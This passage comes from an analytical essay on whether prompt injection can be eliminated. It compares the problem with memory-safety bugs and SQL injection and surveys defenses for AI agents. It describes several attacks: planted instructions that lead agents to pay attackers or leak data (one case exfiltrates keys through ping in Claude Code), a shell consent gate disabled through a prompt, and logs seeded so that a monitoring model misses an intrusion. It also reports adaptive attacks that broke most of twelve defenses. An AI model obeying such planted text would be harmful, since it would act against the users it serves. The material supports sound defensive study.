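A rate estimated from one bug is imprecise, but the conclusion still holds. If such bugs occur independently, finding one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an expected number of up to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. That is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

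The age of the code is a bigger problem. The C and C++ figure includes bugs found over many years, whereas most of Android's Rust is less than three years old, since Android had only 1.5 million lines of it in 2022. The choice of C and C++ code may also inflate the baseline. In 2022 Google reported more than one vulnerability per thousand lines for "many" C and C++ components, naming media, Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range radio used for contactless payment). These components attract researchers because they process data from strangers, so if the 2025 baseline comes mainly from such components, the average for all C and C++ code is lower. The factor of a thousand is therefore doubtful, but Rust would keep a large advantage even if age and the choice of components each inflated the baseline tenfold. It would still be 50 times better on the central estimate and about nine times better at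 the unfavorable edge of the confidence interval.

About 200,000 lines of Android's Rust code, or 4%, are inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as buggy as Android's C and C++ code has historically been, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests several reasons Google has found so few: most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, the blocks sit in small modules that people can reason about, and reviewers give them extra attention, though this last reason depends on the organization. All these figures come from one company with experienced reviewers and a stake in its own strategy. A team that used unsafe blocks carelessly should expect worse results.

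### The near miss, CVE-2025-48530

The one bug in the count was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes AVIF images. OSV's *ASB-A-419563680* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, attributes it to an incorrect bounds check that could allow access outside a buffer. The mistake was in unsafe Rust. An attacker could have combined the bug with others to run code on the phone remotely, without any action by the user. OSV lists it as critical, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-48530* scores it 8.1 out of 10, or high. Android fixed it in *crabbyavif fixes for NV12 crashes*, a code change that addresses crashes on images in NV12, a pixel layout common in video.

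Scudo, Android's default memory allocator, caused the crashes. It places guard pages, which programs cannot read or write, around the larger blocks of memory it hands out. The bug was a linear overflow, so the program ran past the end of the buffer one position after another until it hit a guard page and crashed. Vander Stoep says that Scudo made the bug unexploitable every time, not just with high probability. The crashes also helped engineers find a bug that would otherwise have corrupted memory silently. The crash reports did not at first show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response.

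Here a mitigation guarded against a bug that fell under one of the listed exceptions to the elimination. But an attacker who could choose how far past the buffer to write might have jumped over the guard page, and not every Android phone uses Scudo. Google is trying to make Scudo mandatory, and in the meantime it still issues public identifiers for sufficiently severe bugs that Scudo would block.

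Vander Stoep writes that the bug never reached a public release, but OSV lists Android 16 as affected until the patch of August 1, 2025. The OSV entry may refer to the source code rather than the phones on sale, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the bug did ship, the density estimate stays the same, but Scudo's role matters more.

### Unsafe code, mixed programs and logic bugs

Carlini and colleagues report a similar exception from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a bug in a production virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. A virtual machine monitor runs several virtual computers on one physical machine, and cloud providers depend on it to keep their customers apart. The bug was in an unsafe operation and let a malicious customer write outside the intended memory of the host process. Crashing the host this way would be easy, but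 the model did not manage to build a working exploit. Virtual machine monitors need unsafe operations because they deal with hardware that uses raw addresses.

Programs that mix languages have a wider gap. C and Rust code in the same process share memory, so a bug in the C part can corrupt the Rust part's ordinary data as well as its code pointers. For example, if the bug increases the stored length of a Rust vector, later bounds checks compare the index with the false length and pass. This can happen even if the Rust code has no unsafe blocks and no mistakes. Mergendahl and colleagues conclude that a mixed program is only as secure as its weakest language, and that adding Rust to a hardened C program can even make it less secure. The second conclusion assumes that the C part had near-perfect control-flow integrity, which real programs seldom have. The first matters more in practice, because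 developers usually introduce Rust gradually. Firefox's style engine and video metadata parser, for instance, are in Rust, alongside a great deal of C and C++.

The boundary between the languages can also produce new bugs. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) notes that careless calls to foreign code can break Rust's rules about references, which the compiler relies on when it optimizes.

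Memory-safe languages do not prevent logic bugs. A mail server written entirely in safe Rust can still show one user another's messages if the programmer forgot a permission check. Between 2019 and 2022, Android's security bulletins still listed about 20 vulnerabilities a month, even as memory-safety bugs became much rarer. However, the remaining bugs were less dangerous. In 2022, memory-safety bugs made up 36% of the vulnerabilities in the bulletins but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of those that an attacker could exploit remotely. Google explains that a missing permission check exposes one particular resource, whereas memory corruption can give an attacker access to everything the process can reach. The decline in memory-safety bugs therefore reduced the danger much more than it reduced the total number of vulnerabilities.

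### SQL injection and Google's general method

SQL injection has more in common with prompt injection, since the attacker's text becomes part of a command. Suppose a program looks up records by joining the fixed text "SELECT y FROM table WHERE x = " to whatever the user typed. If the user types "0 OR 1=1", the database treats all of it as part of the command and returns every row. In a parameterized query, the program sends the command with a placeholder, "WHERE x = ?", and passes the user's text separately. The database then only compares x with that text, even if it contains SQL.

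Parameterized queries alone don't eliminate SQL injection, because a programmer can still build a query by joining strings. Kern describes how Google closed this gap by requiring that queries consist only of text that developers wrote into the program's source code. Google's database library accepts queries only in a special type, TrustedSqlString, and the functions that build values of this type accept only such constant text. Code that adds user input to the query text doesn't compile. Only modules that experts have reviewed and placed on a central list are exempt.

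The same procedure works for other classes of bug. Engineers look for risky operations, which are safe only if some condition holds when they run. They enclose each one in a module that ensures the condition without relying on its callers. The compiler or an automatic check then blocks the operation everywhere else. Rust's vector follows this pattern, with array access as the risky operation. Kern calls the method semi-formal because experts usually argue informally that each module is correct, while the type checker covers the rest of the program. In his experience this is enough, since most such bugs came from application code that used a risky operation directly, and few came from well-reviewed libraries.

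A determined programmer can smuggle user input into a TrustedSqlString by looking up each character in a table of constants and joining the results. Java also has features that let code alter another module's private data. Kern accepts these gaps because the method is meant to protect well-meaning developers from their own mistakes, and he says it gives no assurance where developers may be malicious.

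Google has had no reports of SQL injection for more than a decade in the hundreds of applications that use these interfaces. It applied the same approach to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in a web page, and hundreds of web applications now average less than one report a year combined. Flaws could exist without being reported, but these are popular targets and the period is long.

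### Why the change took decades

Languages with bounds checks and automatic memory management are much older than Rust. Most of them, including Java and Go, use a garbage collector, which finds memory that the program can no longer reach and frees it. Mergendahl and colleagues cite garbage collection taking about 25% of processor time in some Go programs, and also causing delays. Developers of operating systems and browsers would not accept that overhead, so they stayed with C and C++. Adding full memory safety to C slowed programs even more.

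Careful programming was no substitute for a memory-safe language. In one of Kern's examples, a C function checks that two numbers are not negative, adds them, and checks that the sum is neither negative nor too large before using it as an array index. The check for a negative sum is there because large enough numbers make the sum wrap around to a negative value. The C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so a compiler may treat it as impossible. Version 14.2 of the widely used GCC compiler deletes that check as redundant, and when the sum overflows, the program reads far outside the array.

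Rust offered safety without a garbage collector, but existing unsafe code remained. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite that engineers expect to take nine months can take more than two years, because the team keeps adding features to the old version and must then add them to the new one. Android avoided this problem by using Rust mainly for new code. This also saved work, at least at Google, where Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and engineers had to roll back medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

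### Porting Bun in eleven days

AI models have made it much cheaper to replace old code too. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and use-after-free bugs kept appearing despite constant automated testing. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's model Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies working at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust version and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, during which they could not have fixed or added anything else, and says the team would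 never have taken that on.

The team had compiled the Zig version for macOS and Linux without bounds checks to make it faster. An early bug in the Rust port came from an old error that wrote one place past the end of a list, and a wrong constant in the new code made that error easier to reach. Rust stopped the program, whereas the unchecked Zig builds would have performed the write. The bug was one of 19 known regressions, all since fixed.

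About 4% of the port's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, mostly single lines that handle a pointer from C++ or call a C library, and Bun still depends on a JavaScript engine written in C++. In one case, the new code called a C library to close a connection and then freed the connection's memory while the library was still using it. The Rust compiler accepted this, but a copy of Claude reviewing the code caught it.

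Sumner has a stake in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a model that it had not yet released. But the Rust version is widely used. Willison (2026) searched the installed program of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code now runs on the new version. Conditions for the port were also unusually good, because Bun's tests are in TypeScript and worked unchanged on the Rust version. They make more than a million individual checks on each of the main platforms. Without such tests, it would be much harder to tell whether a port is faithful to the original.

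## Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability class that can be eliminated

The case for eliminating prompt injection rests on an analogy with memory corruption. As an argument, it runs as follows:

1. Both flaws come from mixing instructions with data.
2. In both, patching single attacks leaves the cause in place.
3. Engineers removed memory corruption by enforcing a separation between instructions and data.
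4. So engineers can remove prompt injection in the same way.

### Testing the premises

Memory corruption comes only partly from mixing instructions with data. Aleph One's attack depends on the mixing, since the processor runs text as code. But an attacker can also overwrite the variable that marks a user as an administrator, without running any data as code. All these attacks read or write outside the intended object. Mixing describes prompt injection better, because prompt injection needs no programming mistake. A programmer could add the length check that Aleph One's program lacked, but nobody forgot a comparable check in the assistant that reads the plumber's email.

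Patching individual attacks leaves the underlying cause in place for both buffer overflows and prompt injection, but it achieves even less against prompt injection. A length check permanently removes one buffer overflow, while a filter that blocks one planted sentence still lets through rewordings of it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, measured how much rewording helps by testing an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 150 situations where the user had not authorized it to send anything. With a fixed set of test emails, the assistant sent a reply in 0.67% of cases. When a second model wrote emails for this particular assistant and revised them after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per situation, the success rate rose to 96.7%. The first drafts alone succeeded 61.4% of the time. Newer models have since replaced this one,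 so the percentages are dated, but the low success rate of the fixed emails was a poor measure of the underlying flaw.

The premise about separation is the weakest. Non-executable memory separates instructions from data, but attackers responded by reusing instructions already in the program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) acknowledges this in a footnote but still presents such separation as a model for agents. Rust eliminated most memory corruption by restricting memory access, and it separates code from data no better than C does. SQL injection fits the premise much better, because parameterized queries keep the command separate from the user's text.

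The history therefore supports a more limited conclusion than step 4. Eliminating a vulnerability class requires a stated rule and a component that enforces it on every path, and both are in doubt for prompt injection.

### The "inherently confusable" deputy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre objects that language models have no built-in way to enforce a separation between instructions and data. As David C explains, a database engine executes commands and stores or compares data, so the two already follow different paths through the software. A parameterized query only has to put the user's text on the data path. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token. Developers can mark which text is data or train a model to give instructions priority, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not inherently make.

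David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose authority is behind each request. David C thinks no such repair exists for language models, so he calls them "inherently confusable".

Measurements by Ye and colleagues support him. In three models, they wrapped text written in the style of a user in the markers for a tool result. Their probe still gave the text an average probability of 79% to 88% of being user text. However, the probe works only because role markers leave a trace in the model's activations, so the model does distinguish between sources, but an attacker can override that distinction by writing in the right style.

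Ariel Fogel of the security foundation OWASP is also pessimistic, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, Australia's signals intelligence agency considers it unfixable and urges controls in the harness, the ordinary software around the model.

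Such controls are possible because the objection applies only to enforcement inside the model. David C himself recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. The rule is clear, and ordinary code could enforce it. But the assistant could then never pay the plumber's invoice, because the plumber has no right to make payments from his customer's account.

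### Agents that have to act on what they read

A looser rule would let the agent do its job. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a mature solution as one that lets a model read untrusted content for information but prevents the content from changing goals, permissions or tool policies. That seems right for the invoice, but it is harder to apply when a user asks an agent to learn a programming interface from its online documentation, because the agent has to follow instructions written by strangers. Control-flow integrity specifies which destinations a program may jump to, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that no equivalent policy specifies which newly found instructions an agent may follow.

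Sometimes the text that determines the agent's action is a factual claim rather than an instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email requesting a travel refund, with a note that the department head has approved it. The right action depends on whether this is true, and an agent that ignores every such claim also ignores real approvals.

They also wrote pairs of emails that differ in a single clause. In one pair, a colleague claims in one email that company policy has pre-authorized the assistant to send acknowledgments, and says in the other that an automated reply would be fine. The assistant should answer both emails if the user asked it to confirm receipt, and neither if the user asked only for a summary. No rule based only on the email can get this right, because the correct action depends on what the user delegated.

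Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a small theorem about the remaining ambiguity. Suppose the plumber's email gives a new account number for the invoice. He may have changed banks, or an attacker may have written the same email from his mailbox. If the agent has exactly the same information in both cases, it pays with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly blocks the honest payment with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more, however good the model is.

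The theorem applies only where such a pair of worlds exists, and it does not prove that one exists in every deployment. Calling the plumber's known phone number, for example, would distinguish the two worlds, so the theorem would no longer apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents become more autonomous, but they do not prove this.

A security rule can take the user's wishes into account. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) count an action as secure only if it meets four conditions. The agent must be pursuing an objective that the user authorized (task alignment), and the action must serve that objective (action alignment). The instruction behind the action must come from an authenticated source (source authorization), and information must flow only where permissions allow (data isolation). This definition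 correctly treats "delete the file" as legitimate when it comes from the user and as an attack when it comes from a web page.

The general rule against prompt injection can be stated, but only in terms that no program can reliably evaluate. To check it, Siu and colleagues need functions they call oracles, including one that identifies which input contained the instruction that led the agent to an action. They say that perfect oracles may not exist. Even a rule as simple as "do not share sensitive data" has this problem, because no formal policy language can decide what is sensitive in a given conversation.

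### The inseparability theorem

Pant and colleagues try to prove that no defense inside the model can be complete. They define a property called semantic-faithful control, which concerns decisions that carry authority, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. The property requires these decisions to depend on what an untrusted text means and not on how someone encoded it. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, *u* and *u*′ two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and *C* the model's probabilities for each such decision. Then the property is

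*C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u*′).

For example, encoding a planted command in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, must not change whether the agent obeys it.

The proof has three parts. The first concerns how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. Call the two distributions of representations *T* (trusted) and *U* (untrusted), and suppose that both sources are equally common. A classifier that answers "trusted" for every representation in some set *A* is wrong with probability

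½[1 − *T*(*A*) + *U*(*A*)].

The best classifier uses the set for which *T*(*A*) − *U*(*A*) is largest. That largest difference is the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The lowest possible error is therefore

*P* = ½(1 − TV).

If the total variation distance is 0.999, the error rate is 0.05%, or one mistake in 2,000. The error rate reaches zero only when the distributions don't overlap at all.

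The second part concerns attention, which combines information from different positions in the text by computing a weighted sum over the positions so far. To read the invoice, the model must give some weight to the untrusted positions, so the attacker's sentences also enter the sum.

The third part is that training covers only finitely many of the unlimited possible encodings of a message. Correct behavior on those does not guarantee correct behavior on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared representation can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

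This is plausible as a claim about what can be guaranteed. But the final step of the proof, that the property actually fails for some pair of texts, doesn't follow, because a model could behave correctly on untested inputs even though nobody could be sure of it.

The proof also assumes that the distributions overlap in the model's later layers, which determine the decision. Overlap is trivial for the raw vectors that enter the model, because the word "the" has the same vector whoever wrote it, but Pant and colleagues only assume it for the later layers. They measured the distance between distributions in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but they compared collected system prompts with ordinary user messages, which differ in content as well as in source. The distance they report also can't establish overlap, since two distributions can be close by that measure without overlapping.

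The error *P* is also not an attack success rate. A mistake about who wrote one harmless word has no consequences, so most errors might never lead to a wrong payment. But an attacker can search for the rare wording that looks trusted, so attacks might succeed far more often than 0.05% of the time. In Pant and colleagues' test, two small models refused all five injection attacks. The attacks changed the length and wording of the answers but not the decision to refuse.

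Semantic-faithful control is also different from resistance to prompt injection, since an agent that obeyed every planted command, in every encoding, would perfectly satisfy the requirement for semantic-faithful control.

The theorem explicitly excludes systems in which an external policy engine decides on tool calls or memory writes. It also excludes models whose architecture separates trusted from untrusted text by construction, rather than through training alone. A payments component that checks the account number against an approved list is a simple policy engine, and the proof does not rule out that it works. If the theorem is correct, it is a reason to enforce policy outside the model.

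### Vulnerability or delivery mechanism

Eliminating prompt injection as a vulnerability class requires agreement on what belongs to the class, and security researchers disagree about that. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker argues that in about 95% of cases (his rough estimate) the injection is only a delivery mechanism, and the vulnerability is what the application lets the model do next.

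Thacker, who has found such bugs himself, describes three ways an email could make an assistant leak a summary of the user's inbox. The assistant could display an image whose web address contains the summary, email the summary to the attacker, or request a web page whose address contains it. The fix for the first is to load images only from trusted sites, for the second to ask the user to approve outgoing email, and for the third to let the assistant open only addresses that the user supplied. If a company files all three reports under "prompt injection", it may dismiss two of them as duplicates.

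Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, argues that prompt injection is a vulnerability because it has the same cause as SQL injection, which everyone calls a vulnerability. In both, commands are confused with data. He compares the application to the Pope and the language model inside it to the Pope's body. The Pope's mission requires him to be close to thousands of strangers, but this still makes him vulnerable, and people who call it a vulnerability will keep looking for ways to reduce it. This is a reasonable argument for the label, but the parallel with SQL injection is weaker than it looks, because a programmer can repair a vulnerable database application with a parameterized query. Human language has no equivalent, as Miessler acknowledges in a note.

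The standard catalog of software weaknesses doesn't settle whether prompt injection is a class that can be eliminated. MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes prompts built in a way that keeps a model from distinguishing user input from the developer's directives. It lists "prompt injection" as an attack-oriented term for modifying prompts, whether through this weakness or another, and adds that indirect injection may have a different root cause.

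Companies record and patch prompt injections as vulnerabilities, but they usually patch the software around the model. GCVE's *Prompt injection bypasses shell tool consent gate in Strands Agents Tools* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, concerns an Amazon toolkit for building agents. The toolkit asked a person for consent before running operating system commands, but a crafted prompt could make the model set a parameter that disabled this check. Amazon fixed the toolkit in a new version, which left the model as susceptible to such prompts as before. In October, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026) recorded a similar repair at GitLab, a software development platform. One user could have inserted text into an agent's instructions and caused commands to run in another user's name.

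Companies also rank these reports by their effects. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions without the victim clicking anything. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. SecurityWeek reports that Google's bounty program for AI bugs pays up to $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in its flagship products and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data.

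Some writers would drop the idea of a single vulnerability. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) treat the injection as only the first of seven stages in an attack. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) recommends handling injections like malware and reporting flaws in an agent's architecture rather than individual prompts.

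Much of this dispute goes away if a vulnerability class must have both a common cause and a rule that every member breaks. Miessler is right that the attacks share a cause, but nobody has a checkable rule for that cause. Thacker's three leaks each break a rule that a programmer can write. It therefore makes sense to define classes by what the attacker achieves when the goal is to eliminate them.

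### Four effects of one email

The plumber's email could do four different kinds of damage. Each would need a different rule.

| Effect | In the invoice example | Rule that would eliminate it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested tool call | The assistant forwards the user's bank statements | The user's request alone determines which calls the agent may make |
| Requested call with altered arguments | The payment goes to the attacker's account | Each sensitive argument comes from a source the user has approved for it |
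| Leak through a permitted channel | The assistant sends the plumber a receipt, as the user asked, and includes her account balance, which the attacker reads in his mailbox | Private data reaches only people allowed to see it |
| False content in the answer | The assistant tells the user that her bank has a new phone number, which is the attacker's | Everything in the answer is true |

The rule against unrequested calls can be stated exactly. For a given user request, the set of calls the agent may make must be the same whatever the email contains. "Pay the plumber's invoice" permits the agent to read the inbox and make one payment, so no email can add permission to forward bank statements. Systems that plan their steps before reading any untrusted text enforce rules of this kind.

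An attacker could still prevent a permitted call, for example by convincing the agent that the invoice has already been paid. The system might also make mistakes when translating the user's words into a set of permitted calls, though the attacker's text has no influence on those mistakes. The rule does not fit a request such as "do whatever my accountant's email asks," because the email then determines the calls. A system has to refuse such a request or give up the guarantee for it.

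Whether a rule can be written to prevent an altered argument depends on the argument. An account number can come from a list of payees that the user approved earlier. If the plumber is new, however, the number exists only in his email, and an attacker who controls the mailbox also controls everything in it that might confirm the number. Without outside evidence, the agent can't tell whether the number is the plumber's or the attacker's. The amount has to come from the invoice whether or not the plumber is new. A rule can cap the amount but can't establish that the plumber charged $400.

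This effect would persist even if instructions were perfectly separated from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an attacker's data can corrupt a tool's arguments even when the agent follows no planted instruction.

Microsoft (2025) describes data theft as one of the most widely demonstrated effects of indirect prompt injection. A rule against leaks has to restrict the data itself, because a list of permitted tools is not enough. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code once required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not for "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. A planted instruction could make the agent read secret keys from a file and ping an address containing them, and looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

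Information-flow control labels each item of data with the people allowed to read it and checks the labels before anything leaves the system. It needs exceptions. For example, a plumber has to learn that the user paid him, even though the payment is also private information about her account. The rules also have to cover indirect signals. If an attacker can influence the amounts the agent pays, the cents in two payments are enough to convey a four-digit PIN. A system can eliminate leaks through the channels its designers have listed, but this doesn't guarantee that data can't leak through others.

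False content is the effect of prompt injection that developers can't write an adequate rule against. A program can't check whether an answer is true, and a summary of an email has to depend on what the email contains. Developers can enforce something weaker, such as showing the source beside each statement. A user would then see that a new phone number for her bank came from the plumber's email, though she may still call it.

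Thacker puts his remaining 5% of cases here. He imagines a model that reads security logs and raises alerts, and an attacker who plants text in the logs to make it ignore a real intrusion. Only a person reviewing everything could reliably catch the omission, and then the model would serve no purpose. The recruiter's CV-scoring software has the same weakness, because its score is a judgment about text the candidate wrote. Developers can make such systems harder to manipulate, but David C advises that if an employer can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

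## Training, filters and prompt formatting as ways to raise attacker cost

An injection attack on the invoice assistant has four steps. The planted sentences reach the model, the model treats them as instructions, it outputs a tool call that serves the attacker, and the surrounding program runs the call. Many defenses for agents act on the model or its input and output text and leave the program unchanged. Classifiers that screen incoming text act on the first step, prompt formatting and training act on the second, and some classifiers inspect the tool call at the third.

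### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defense is to tell the model which text is untrusted. The developer puts the plumber's email between delimiters, such as XML tags, and states in the system prompt that everything between them is data. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text more thoroughly, for example by putting a special character between its words. A sandwich prompt repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the prompt ends with the real task.

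An attacker can try to forge a closing tag, which the program can prevent by deleting such tags from the email. But many attacks don't need one. In one successful attack on a sandwich prompt, which repeats the user's request after the email, Nasr and colleagues presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request doesn't help against this kind of attack, because the malicious action appears to be part of fulfilling it.

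### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

In instruction-hierarchy training, developers rank the roles, usually with the system prompt first, then the user, then tool results. They fine-tune the model on conversations in which lower-ranked text conflicts with higher-ranked text and the target answer follows the higher-ranked text. They also include examples without conflicts so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

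StruQ (structured queries) is a defense for applications with a fixed instruction and changing data. A front end puts the instruction and data in separate fields marked by reserved tokens and removes any copies of those tokens from the data. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples with a planted instruction in the data field and a target response that ignores it.

SecAlign trains on pairs of responses to the same poisoned input. One response, *y*⁺, answers the user, and the other, *y*⁻, obeys the attacker. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

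−log σ(β[Δ(*y*⁺) − Δ(*y*⁻)]),

where Δ(*y*) is the change in the log-probability of response *y* since training began, σ is the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The quantity shrinks as the gap between the two responses widens. Training therefore makes obedience to the attacker less likely relative to the right answer on the training examples. It doesn't forbid obedience there, and it puts no constraint on inputs outside the training set.

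Training on a fixed set of attacks also becomes less effective as attackers adapt. Nasr and colleagues point to image classifiers, where training on precomputed attacks failed against adaptive ones. Generating new attacks against the current model throughout training worked better, although the resulting robustness covered only the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

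### Classifiers and hidden checks

An injection classifier is a separate model that labels text as safe or suspicious. Many are versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, fine-tuned on ordinary prompts and known attacks. If the classifier flags the plumber's email, the program withholds the email or returns a standard refusal. The attacker then has to write text that gets past the classifier and still gets the agent to follow its instructions.

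Attackers can often get past a filter because a good injection looks like office mail. Nasr and colleagues found one that cited a company policy requiring whoever reschedules a meeting to delete a certain tracking file. Some companies do have such policies, so a classifier that sees the sentence without its context can't block it without also blocking many legitimate messages.

Two other defenses resemble stack canaries. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool results. If the second run produces the same tool call as the first, the call probably came from planted text, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

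### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Their attacks all follow one loop: propose candidate texts, score the system's responses, keep the best candidates and use them to write the next batch. They ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks calculate from the model's internals which changes of wording would help. They were the least reliable, because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects.
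- Reinforcement learning updates the weights of an attacking model according to its scores.
- Search attacks use a genetic algorithm, with a language model rewriting the most successful texts.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best.

| Defense | Approach | Success of automated adaptive attack |
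|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Optimized prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Reserved tokens and training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Successor to SecAlign, for agents | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
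| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run with another request | 95% |

Most of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo's static attacks, the rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The rows aren't comparable because each defense was tested on its own benchmark. For example, StruQ's test only required the attacker to make the model print a fixed phrase, which is easier than getting a payment.

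Keeping MELON's design secret gave limited protection. An attacker who knew nothing about the defense succeeded 76% of the time, because some texts happened to trigger the malicious call only in the real run. An attacker who knew the full design raised the rate to 95% by telling any system that was only summarizing to ignore the planted instruction. Data Sentinel failed against texts that redefined the task instead of openly replacing it. Both attacks avoid triggering the defense's check, much as a precise memory write can leave a stack canary unchanged.

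Human participants broke every defense they faced. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching, 123 on classifiers at the strictest setting, and 69 on MELON. The search attack succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The counts of successful attacks don't include failed attempts, so they are poor evidence of how much work an attack took.

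Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense would hold, not how much work attackers needed to break it. With the prompting defenses, they saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defense and without it. This suggests that attackers had to invent very little to get past these defenses, whereas non-executable memory forced them to invent code reuse.

### Up to 500 rounds against nine configurations

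*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring attacker cost, because it counts the rounds each defense survived. In its test of direct injection, an automated user tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's system prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both attacker and defender, with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker sent ten prompts per round, kept the best five, and rewrote them or tried another of more than 40 strategies.

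Each secret that appeared word for word in a response scored 0.30, and the bot's name and phrases copied from the prompt added a little to the total. Deep and colleagues counted a defense as broken at a score of 0.9, which in practice required all three secrets to leak. The undefended chatbot revealed its whole prompt in round 9.

| Configuration | Round in which it broke | Prompts sent by then |
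|---|---|---|
| Input screening (patterns and a classifier) | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Delimiters around user text | 84 | 840 |
| Priority labels in the prompt | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |
| All of the above | Not within 500 | 5,000 |
| Output filter | Not within 500 | 5,000 |
| All of the above with the output filter | Not within 500 | 5,000 |

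Deep and colleagues call the priority labels an instruction hierarchy, but they only wrote the labels into the prompt and did no training. The order of the first five rows may also be partly due to luck, since each row appears to come from a single extended campaign.

Breaking the best single prompt defense took about 30 times as many rounds as breaking the undefended chatbot. That is a real increase in effort, but an automated attacker can still easily send 2,770 prompts unless the operator notices them. Attack scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round, so a short test would have made the defenses look stronger than they were. After 25 rounds, the longest-lasting defense had leaked nothing worse than a phrase from its instructions.

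Layering the defenses worked much better. With every defense except the output filter switched on, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, and revealing a single secret word for word would have scored 0.30, so no attack did that. This is some of the best evidence that defenses which fail separately can work when combined, but Deep and colleagues did not measure whether the layered chatbot could still help ordinary users.

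Deep and colleagues put most weight on the output filter, which blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. With the filter on, the test recorded no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks. But the scoring also looked for copied text, so the filter blocked nearly everything that could have counted as a leak. They acknowledge that a secret spelled out letter by letter or encoded in base64 would have passed the filter and not been counted. The filter eliminates exact copying of listed text, because ordinary code can check every response for it, but it only mitigates disclosure overall. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a security testing vendor that the paper recommends.

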